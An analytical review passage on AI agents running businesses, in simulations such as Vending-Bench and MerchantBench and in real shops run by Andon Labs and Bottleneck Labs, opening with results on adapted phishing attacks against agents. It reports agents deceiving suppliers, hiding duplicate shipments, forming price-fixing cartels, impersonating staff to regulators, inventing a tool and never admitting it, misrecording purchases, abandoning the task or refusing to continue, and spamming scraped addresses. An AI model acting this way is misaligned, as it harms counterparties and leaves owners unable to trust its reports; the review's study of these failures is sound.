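Tan and colleagues used small batches of single emails and scored the agents' chosen actions and replies without carrying them out. The exact rates may not hold up, but the contrast between old and adapted emails is large, which suggests that a perfect score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that an agent is safe. Sonnet 5's results show that adaptation doesn't defeat every model, at least with this much effort.

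It is less clear how the strongest models of late 2026 would fare against a more persistent attacker. *AutoPI* also adapts its attacks, but it leaves out Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 because hundreds of attempts per scenario would have exceeded the budget. A real attacker has less reason to worry about that cost, since the agent's owner pays for the agent to read each email.

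## Simulated businesses that run for a year

A phishing test ends once the agent has dealt with the email, but an agent running a business is affected by its decisions for much longer, because money it wastes in March is unavailable in April. Several research groups now simulate businesses over months or a full year, and the agent's only instruction is to make money. These simulations are the closest laboratory equivalent of having an agent run a real shop.

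### How Vending-Bench works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) set the pattern for these simulations. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents in business. The agent runs one vending machine with twelve slots, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day for the location. The run ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

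A typical purchase takes several steps:

1. The agent uses a search engine to find out what sells in vending machines and which wholesalers are nearby.
2. It emails a wholesaler. Overnight, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the reply, using real information about that company.
3. The agent orders by email, giving the quantities, a delivery address and an account to charge. The goods reach its storeroom a few days later.
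4. It tells a second agent to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. The second agent stands in for the person or robot who would do the physical work.
5. It moves on to the next day and receives a report of sales and new email.

The customers are a formula. For each product, GPT-4o picks a base level of daily sales, a reference price p₀ and an elasticity e, which measures how strongly the price affects sales. In simplified form, for a price p,

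sales = base × ( 1 + e · (p − p₀) / p₀ )

The simulation then adjusts the result for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products, and adds some random noise. Suppose a drink has base sales of 10 a day, a reference price of $2, an elasticity of −1.5 and a wholesale cost of $1. At $2 it makes a profit of $10 a day. At $2.20 sales fall to 8.5 but profit rises to $10.20, and at $2.50 profit drops to about $9.38. The agent sees none of these numbers and has to find a good price by trying different ones.

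At each step, the agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. For anything older, it relies on a scratchpad, a store of labelled facts and a database it can search by meaning. A run lasts 2,000 messages, however many simulated days that covers. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus the cash still in the machine and the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

### The breakdowns of 2025

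Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. They also had one person with no prior knowledge of the task play for five hours through the same kind of interface.

| Operator | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day sales stopped | Average day memory filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) | – |
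| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Two models beat the person on average, though the person's run covered only 67 days, which probably favors Sonnet in the comparison. Four of the nine models ended with less than the $500 they started with. The variation between runs matters more than the averages. Sonnet's best runs greatly outperformed the person, but in its worst run it sold nothing.

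Most breakdowns began with the same simple mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived, though they might come later in the day. It told the second agent to restock, received an error message and strayed from the task, when it only needed to wait and check again.

In the shortest Sonnet run, the agent decided to close the business, which the simulation doesn't allow. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to continue. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money, although the goods had arrived. It shortened its deadlines for legal action from 30 days to one second and demanded $30,926.50 in a dispute over $272.50. For about 1,300 messages, an o3-mini agent typed out the names of its tools instead of calling them. A few runs recovered,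 including one by Gemini 2.0 Flash after the agent noticed the date on an old delivery email.

Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input length can't be the whole reason models stopped selling. They compared the day each model filled its context window, which limits its memory, with the day it stopped selling, and found a correlation of only 0.167 across the nine models. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context filled, and Haiku stopped long before its context filled.

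That conclusion is reasonable, but we can't conclude much more from nine averages. When the context is full, old messages also start to drop out, and losing a supplier's terms could hurt the business weeks later. However, GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token memory than with a 30,000-token one, though this is only one, fairly weak model.

### How a $20 mistake grows

Small errors can do lasting damage without any meltdown, because a young business buys its next stock with the money from selling its last. Suppose an agent is down to $108 and buys drinks at $1 to sell at $1.50. On the morning of day 1 it sets aside $8 for four days of fees and spends $100 on drinks. They arrive the next morning, sell out by the evening of day 4 and bring in $150. On day 5 the agent sets aside another $8 and spends the remaining $142 on drinks.

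A second agent makes one mistake, spending $20 of its first order on a flavour that nobody buys. A third makes the same mistake, blames the location for its poor sales and orders nothing from day 5 to day 8.

| Cash on the morning of | No mistake | $20 mistake | $20 mistake, then four days without ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $108 | $108 | $108 |
| Day 5 | $150 | $120 | $120 |
| Day 9 | $213 | $168 | $112 |
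| Day 13 | $307.50 | $240 | $156 |

The loss from the $20 mistake grows by half with each round of orders, reaching $30 by day 5 and $67.50 by day 13. It stops growing once the agent can afford all the stock its customers will buy, so the same mistake late in a successful year would cost little more than $20. The third agent's four idle days cost it another $84, more than the mistake that caused them. In the real runs, too, the wrong response usually did more harm than the original error.

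### Vending-Bench 2 and its rising scores

Andon Labs has since replaced the benchmark with a harder one, *Vending-Bench 2*, partly because of what went wrong with its physical vending machines. According to the benchmark's page, a run covers a full simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, and even the honest ones expect to bargain. Deliveries come late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent gets better tools for notes and reminders. The score is the bank balance on the last day, so a sensible agent runs down its stock as the year ends.

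The human benchmark here is an estimate rather than a score achieved by a person. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The best average AI score has tripled since late 2025 but is still about a quarter of that.

| When | Best model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
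|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | just under $5,500 | 9% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 13% |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |

Futurism reported the first two results. The last comes from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short item by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Astra by $969, less than the $1,074 margin that Andon Labs gives for Astra's average, so the two are close to a tie.

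In September, Andon Labs fitted a straight line to the record scores and found that they were rising by $822 a month. At that rate, models would need nearly five more years to reach $63,000. Less than a year of data is a poor basis for projecting that far ahead, and the $63,000 is itself an estimate.

The top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and find goods at good prices, by bargaining or by changing suppliers. In 2025, by contrast, every model on average eventually stopped selling. But the improvement isn't uniform. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 and cost $104 per run in model fees, compared with $810 for Astra. Grok 4.7 made $10,537, and Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than its predecessor.

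Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 had already done worse than Opus 4.7, and Andon Labs at first suspected a fault in the benchmark. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Petersson linked the drop in Opus 4.8 to Anthropic's statement that it had removed a part of training meant to develop business skills. Nobody has tested this explanation in isolation. If he is right, a model's profit over the simulated year depends on the developer's training choices as well as the model's general capability.

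### Competing machines and price-fixing

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each gets its own score. The rules leave open whether to cooperate, so any cartel is the agents' own idea.

In February 2026, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into an agreement to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World. In a July round, the agents knew their rivals were AIs but not which model ran which vending machine, because they went by human names, according to TechFeed. They all bought drinks at $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026).

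A machine can make much more money by charging a cent less than its rivals. Suppose three machines share 30 customers a day and all charge $2.15. Each sells ten drinks and makes a profit of $6.50. If one cuts its price to $2.14 and every customer goes to the cheapest machine, it sells 30 drinks and makes $19.20, while the others sell none. Sol finished the July round first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

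These agents were told to make money and began fixing prices to do so. This is evidence that they form subgoals, though not ones an owner would want, since price-fixing is illegal in most countries. The behavior varies a good deal between models. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other internal simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

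However, all three models in the September tests deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. Grok 4.7 wrote a standing policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes, so the same notes that help an agent persist in its purpose also preserved a dishonest habit.

Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning showed that it deliberately made the statement up. GPT-6 Astra never lied by this definition, yet it earned more than any other model the company had tested by then. A high score therefore doesn't require dishonesty, though dishonesty may raise a weaker negotiator's score.

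### MerchantBench: an online shop with late bad news

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shop where problems take longer to appear than in a vending machine business, where each morning's report shows what sold. The agent lists products from a catalogue of 98,843 real items on 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace, and holds no stock. When a customer orders, the shop buys the item from the supplier at once, but it cannot use the customer's payment until some time after delivery. An agent that sells a lot can therefore run out of cash. Refunds and bad reviews may arrive even later, so the agent may sell many more of a faulty product before it learns of the fault.

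Each run starts with 2,000 yuan in cash, a 1,000-yuan deposit that covers unpaid fines, and room for 50 listings. The agent can act twice a day for 365 simulated days. Shi and colleagues tested eight models in two harnesses, three runs each. ReAct is a minimal loop, while Hermes adds code execution, planning, memory and reusable skills. For comparison, they recruited three people with no online selling experience and wrote a simple program that follows fixed rules. The activity column shows the share of decision points at which the operator acted during its least active 30 days.

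| Operator | Average final net assets (yuan) | Orders | Activity in the quietest 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 217,610 | 9,442 | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40,890 | 996 | 99% |
| Fixed rules | 24,480 | 1,605 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6, Hermes | 23,960 | 3,398 | 18% |

The best combination of model and harness earned 27.3% of what the novices did, and 6 of the 16 combinations earned less than the fixed rules. Some agents became less active as the run went on. In one run, Kimi K2.6 showed a failure of completion judgement when it concluded on day 104 that the store couldn't recover, then did nothing at 355 of the remaining 523 decision points, although it still had useful moves available.

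Other agents kept acting on false beliefs. An Opus 4.8 agent inferred that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, which isn't how the simulation works, and its range shrank from 47 products to three. A Qwen3.7-Max agent misremembered the end of the year as day 285 and stopped filling empty slots with 83 days left.

In the ReAct harness, GPT-5.6 Sol was active at almost every decision point all year and made nearly as many tool calls as the people did, but it earned less than a fifth as much, so persistence alone wouldn't have closed the gap. The people spent more per item as their cash grew and shifted towards products that were in season, while several models kept selling the same kind of cheap goods. The harness also mattered, as it did in ARC-AGI-3. Hermes raised final assets by 53% on average.

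### What a simulated shop can show

All these tests measure how well an agent sticks to one goal set by someone else. Under the Vending-Bench 2 prompt, the agent is "judged solely" on its final bank balance. It can choose its products, suppliers and prices, but it can't change what the business is. In one of the 2025 runs, a Sonnet agent blamed its poor sales on the location and began looking into permits for another site. The location wasn't the problem, so this counted as drift. Looking for another site could have been a good idea in a real city, but the simulation had no way to reward it.

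The simulation tests resource acquisition more narrowly. The agent has to turn $500 into more money, but a formula generates the customers, so the agent doesn't have to win them over. It does have to persuade suppliers, and this is where the simulation is easiest to exploit. In one run, Opus 5.5 falsely told a new supplier that its current supplier charged certain prices. The current supplier had refused to offer those prices, but the new one matched them. A real wholesaler might have checked the claim, or remembered the lie in later dealings.

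In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) criticise the Vending-Bench series, arguing that suppliers run by a language model are noisy and open to manipulation. In their simulated year of online trading, fixed rules decide every price and concession, and a language model only puts the decisions into words. About a quarter of the suppliers turn fraudulent. When the agent's history grows too long, the harness deletes the oldest part, and the agent can keep at most 20 notes. This makes the benchmark a fairly direct test of persistence after earlier context is lost.

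GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of 18 models, growing its starting capital about 14-fold, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Opus 4.7 was best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud but ranked only in the middle on profit. A model's final balance alone doesn't show these differences. Most of the models stayed in business, but 16 showed no clear sign of learning to get better prices on repeat purchases as the year went on.

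The agent may also work out that the shop isn't real. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2, with $9,628. According to 新智元, it recalled from the published paper that each product has an elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It treated a supplier's closure as a set-up and customers' complaints as test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributed only part of the poor result to this caution. The suspicion had some basis, since according to the benchmark's published description, suppliers cheat and go out of business. But the score can't separate poor business sense from the effects of guessing about the test, and this problem will grow as more models train on papers about the tests they later take.

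## Real shops run by an AI agent for months

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested matters less in a real shop, because the customers and money are real. But real shops give researchers less control, because nobody can rerun a year of trading with a different model. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, set up the best-known examples, first with vending machines in offices and then, in spring 2026, with a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

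### Project Vend: a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent nicknamed Claudius in charge of a fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder, and it talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Anthropic gave it web search, a place to keep notes and an email tool. The emails went only to Andon Labs staff, who played the wholesaler without telling the agent. They also restocked the fridge.

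Claudius found suppliers quickly and started a pre-order service after an employee suggested one, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. After someone jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, it bought a batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

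Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced that it would scrap discount codes, but it did not persist with that decision and was offering them again within days.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with "Sarah", a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It claimed to have visited the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family, to sign its contract. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then made up a meeting in which security had explained the episode as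 an April Fool's joke, and returned to normal work.

Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this. It notes that the set-up was somewhat deceptive, since Anthropic had told Claudius it was using email when the messages went through Slack.

### New models, new rules and a chief executive

By December 2025, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared and Claudius's business had expanded to New York and London, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which covers the second phase. In this phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had software for tracking customers and orders, an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before it quoted them.

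Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set targets and had to approve financial decisions. One of its messages gave a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and revenue so far of $2,649.20, but miscalculated the difference by about $64. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But it approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop an item's full price, while a discount would have cost only part of it. Anthropic suspects the shop made money in spite of its chief executive. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning, which Anthropic eventually stopped with firmer prompts.

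The remaining errors were often legal. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents supported the idea, and Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound before another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, tried to hire the witness as a security officer for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage.

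### How much the newer models explain

Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the instructions over the same months, so the profit figures don't show how much each change mattered. Other machines provide a partial comparison. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, run by six different models. By August 2025 they had sold goods worth more than $14,000, but none had made a meaningful profit, even though staff stepped in regularly.

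One of those agents showed that a newer model alone didn't fix the problem. It ran on Sonnet 4, the model with which Claudius began its second phase. It announced a happy hour at which everything cost $1 and confirmed that the offer included a Tesla Cybertruck. It then sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It sought guidance from Andon Labs and canceled the orders only after someone asked whether the scheme was affordable.

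The rules Anthropic added directly address these mistakes. An agent that has to look up a product's cost before quoting a price is unlikely to sell a car for a dollar, whichever model it runs on. Anthropic counts these required steps among its most effective changes, and they probably explain most of the recovery in profit margins. Better models may explain more of the improvement in finding goods and completing sales, since newer models also did better in simulated shops. Some of the gain came from changes outside the agent, as Andon Labs bought a laser engraver that made tungsten cubes profitable and employees got bored of asking for deals.

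Cash, the chief executive, ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its blind spots, so its second opinion added little judgement. Written procedures worked better because they contained judgement that people had already exercised. But a rule only helps with mistakes its writer foresaw, and nobody at Anthropic had foreseen the onion mistake.

### Journalists as customers

By the end, Anthropic's staff were not testing the agent very hard, so the company let the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal* test both the original and the improved set-up. The newsroom agent was supposed to order stock, set prices and make a profit, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Instead, reporters "systematically manipulated" it into giving away its entire stock, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is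 Now Running a Store*. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper, says they persuaded it to start a kind of socialist revolution, with free snacks and a PlayStation 5.

Journalists looking for a story push harder than most customers, but the goods were real, and their only method was conversation, which any customer can use.

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a later newsroom that had less success. About 25 *Fortune* editors and reporters tried to trick Vendo, an Andon Labs agent assigned to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to obtain firearms and marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior staff. This is some evidence of progress, but it is weaker than it looks. Claudius had also refused dangerous requests in its first phase, but it gave in to friendly customers who wanted a better price.

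Vendo's trouble came from ordinary work. While handling dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

### Andon Market: from one instruction to an open shop

Andon Labs gave its next agent, Luna, much more to decide. The founders signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna's only instruction was to open a store and make a profit.

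Luna designed the brand, chose the stock and set the prices and opening hours. It found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. It also arranged waste collection and a security system. It advertised for staff on Indeed and held about 20 interviews of 5 to 15 minutes, as News Anyway reports. When one applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna answered that it was an AI and had no face. It turned down students of physics and computer science because they had no retail experience.

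The shop opened in April 2026, but Luna had failed to schedule anyone to work on opening day (SFist, 2026). It had also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan, according to the OECD's AI incident database entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026). Soon afterwards Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders told KTVU was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*).

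Luna turned one sentence into a working shop, which is stronger evidence of subgoal formation than anything in the simulations, where the designers had already decided what kind of business to run. Its choices within the shop were less impressive. It ordered too many kinds of scented candle and priced Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb at $48, when the book normally sells for $25.

### Where the $100,000 went

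Published accounts differ on how much money the shop had left. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which summarises a *New York Times* report, says the shop was "down $62,000" after four months, which would leave $38,000. etailment, a German retail news site drawing on *Der Spiegel* and the technology site T3n, reports that a little over $60,000 was left after five months. The newsletter LobsterBlog gives the exact balance at five months as $61,186. The most likely explanation is that "down $62,000" is a slip for "down to $62,000", which fits the other two figures.

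With that settled, simple arithmetic gives a rough picture of the first five months.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Starting budget | $100,000 |
| Balance after five months | $61,186 |
| Fall in the balance | $38,814 |
| Sales | about $20,000 |
| Implied spending (fall in the balance plus sales) | about $59,000 |
| Five months' rent at $7,500 | $37,500 |
| Fees to Anthropic for the model, paid by Andon Labs | about $20,000 |

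If the rent came out of Luna's budget, only about $21,000 would remain for fitting out the shop, buying stock and paying two or three people for several months. That is implausibly little, so Andon Labs probably pays some of the rent or wages separately. The true loss would then be larger than the fall in the balance.

Sales of $20,000 come to about $4,000 a month, or roughly $130 a day. In April, Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. At the current rate, sales wouldn't cover the rent even if the goods cost nothing, and they only just match the bill for running Luna.

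### The forgotten attendance policy

Luna wrote an attendance policy for its staff and then lost track of it. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan, Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training over several months but took no contractual action. Entrepreneur describes an even milder response, with Luna saying nothing stronger than "no worries" or "no stress" about 27 late arrivals among the staff.

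Andon Labs eventually intervened, asking Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs made the dismissal public in August. In LobsterBlog's account of a report in *TIME*, Luna had an even smaller role, first proposing a formal warning and moving to dismissal only after a manager made clear that this was the desired outcome.

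The case is more useful as evidence about memory than as the first time an AI fired a person, which is how headlines presented it. The policy was still in Luna's notes, and Luna could find and apply it as soon as someone told it to look, but nothing in its daily routine prompted it to check lateness against the rule. A human manager would have noticed the lateness without a written policy, and co-founder Lukas Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

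A better model may not fix this. In July, when Luna was running on the newer Claude Fable 5, an employee warned that they would be half an hour late, then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded "no issue". Andon Labs also replayed the dismissal on seven leading models. In a post reproduced in an Indian news report, Sakshi's *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!*, the company wrote that most models would have made the same decision. But the replay presumably began after somebody had raised the matter, which Luna had failed to do.

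Out of the same leniency, Luna approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left the shop unstaffed and closed. Luna also offered to send an employee an advance through the payment service Venmo, where it had no account. Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, told the *New York Times*, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation."

### A café in Stockholm

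Andon Labs opened its café in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. When Mona received the lease, it drew up a prioritised list of tasks, including food registration, the landlord's approvals and the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. It hired two baristas within weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

Mona provides the best evidence of resource acquisition in these trials, because it raised money in ways nobody had laid out for it. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffee vouchers to give away. A start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks.

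The headline about booming business was premature. *Meet Mona*, an Associated Press report in Daily Sabah, said that sales since opening had passed $5,700, but that the agent was struggling to make a profit and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and paid for emergency deliveries instead. One arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off. In 48 hours, Mona placed ten orders with one supplier and wasted $106 on delivery.

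Other mistakes came from a lack of knowledge about the kitchen. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to the company's own account, quoted in Willison (2026). The baristas displayed its odder purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. More seriously, Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

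### What people supplied

In each business, people did part of the work that the word "autonomous" assigns to the agent.

| Ability | Best evidence from the shops | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal formation | Luna chose the concept, stock, prices and staff | The goal of profit, the premises, and in Project Vend the rules for pricing |
| Resource acquisition | Mona sold vouchers and naming rights | Capital, lease, bank card, a legal company and the model fees |
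| Persistence across sessions | Luna kept a shop open for five months | Memory tools, reminders about profit, and the request to look up the policy |
| Coping with hostile parties | Vendo rejected a forged letter | Cancelled orders, review of emails, and corrections from colleagues |
| Completion judgement | Vendo's conference goods arrived in time | Customers and staff who noticed what was missing |

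The legal cover Andon Labs provides matters more than the capital, since human founders also start with other people's money. Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works at Andon Market, with guaranteed pay, and has had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law, according to *Der Spiegel*'s reporting in etailment. The magazine Success reports that Luna paid the women it hired $2 an hour less than a man. Luna can't be sued for that, so any claim would have to be against Andon Labs. An agent with no company behind it would have to find a person willing to sign the lease and answer for its mistakes.

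Oversight is the hardest contribution to measure. At Andon Market, a monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company when Luna breaks them, and a staff member is Luna's main contact. In the vending trials, a human reviewer stopped an agent's email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing its algorithms. Andon Labs found that reminding agents of their profit goal helped them stay on track despite a stream of exploitative requests. Each reminder supplies some of the persistence that the trial is meant to test, and nobody has published how often the shops needed one.

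People also had to catch false reports. When an Andon Labs founder asked an agent running on GPT-5 how it was placing Amazon orders, it described a tool that didn't exist. When pressed, it invented a name and a list of inputs for the tool, and it never admitted making them up. An owner who didn't know the system would have had little reason to doubt the answers.

### Novelty, publicity and changing models

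Andon Market's sales may overstate how well Luna runs the shop, because some people came to see the AI. Luna acknowledged this in *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post written 13 days into trading, and added that curiosity "won't sustain a three-year lease". An April visitor wrote in iter.ca's *andon market review* that the agent was knowledgeable on the shop's phone, but that two employees appeared to have nothing to do. The shop had no customers when a reporter from the news site SFGATE visited in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Novelty can also hurt by attracting people who come to break the agent, as happened in the newsroom.

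The operators also have a commercial interest in how these shops are portrayed. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, calls the shop a marketing tool for Andon Labs, which announced in September that it was opening its platform to others. Petersson told *Fortune* in June that he didn't think people could do much better than the company's AI at running a vending machine, but he gave no figures. Failures also attract publicity, since an exploding egg gets more coverage than a correct delivery. The published incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often things go wrong.

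Luna also did not run on a single model throughout its five months at Andon Market. Different reports name Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 as its model, and the OECD entry also mentions Google models. If Luna handled a supplier better in August than in April, the cause could be the model, the harness or its accumulated notes.

Andon Market also had no human-run shop to compare it with. The founders never expected it to make much money, and a newcomer with the same rent might also have lost money in the first five months. The specific errors are therefore better evidence about the agent than the loss is. For example, almost any manager would have scheduled someone to work on opening day, whatever the location.

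## Trials in which agents start a business with real money

The founders of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, signed the lease before their agent took over, and employees open the door each morning. In other trials, an agent starts with little more than a bank balance and a computer, and sells something online. These trials need no premises, so researchers can run several models side by side. But they last only a few days, so their profit figures are hard to interpret.

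### One agent, one app, 24 hours

In July 2026, Bottleneck Labs, a company that publishes experiments with autonomous agents, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a working iPhone app called GutCheck. According to Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent had an unlocked Mac, an email address, $350 and the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now." The app started with 61 users. A day later it had 66 users and no new revenue, and the agent had $250.50 left.

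The agent began sensibly by checking its cash, users and subscriptions, making several useful changes to the code, and deciding that finding customers mattered more than further engineering. It then spent most of the day looking for a place to advertise. It couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, and login errors kept it from buying adverts through Apple or Meta.

The agent's best idea was to ask for help from Jeffrey Roberts, the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome. It emailed him to ask if it could promote the app on the group's forum. He agreed, but a check for bots blocked the agent, so it asked him to post the message himself, and he did. This is a small case of resource acquisition, since nobody had told the agent about Roberts.

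The agent's other methods were worse. It paid $99.50 for 50 testers to raise the user count, and set up the campaign so that they had an incentive to buy the app. Any revenue from them would have been the agent's own money coming back. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, starting from a discounted $4.99 a year and ending at zero.

Some of the problems came from the harness. One of the agent's payment cards didn't work because of a fault at the provider that Bottleneck Labs hadn't caught in testing. The agent caused others itself. It logged in to a second card service with the wrong email address and found an empty wallet. It also didn't notice that its web browser was using up the computer's memory until the machine restarted, and it lost three hours as a result.

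Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447. The balance fell by $99.50, exactly the price of the testers, so the other $347.50 was presumably the cost of running the model.

### Seven agents with $300 each

The second trial let the agents choose their business. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) describes seven models that each had a Mac, $300, an email address and an account with the payments company Stripe for 72 hours. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Together the agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors. They received no money from customers, and the only payment was $5 that Grok 4.5 made to itself.

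All the agents described in detail quickly settled on something to sell, so forming a first subgoal wasn't the obstacle. Grok 4.5 chose résumé rewriting, reasoning that people pay quickly for that help. GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair a company's landing page within 48 hours. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sold audits of public software projects.

The agents had much more trouble finding customers. Sol sent 20 messages and got no replies. Grok collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from the forum Hacker News and emailed them so often that one recipient, who was getting the spam about three times a day, started a public thread to ask if others were getting it too.

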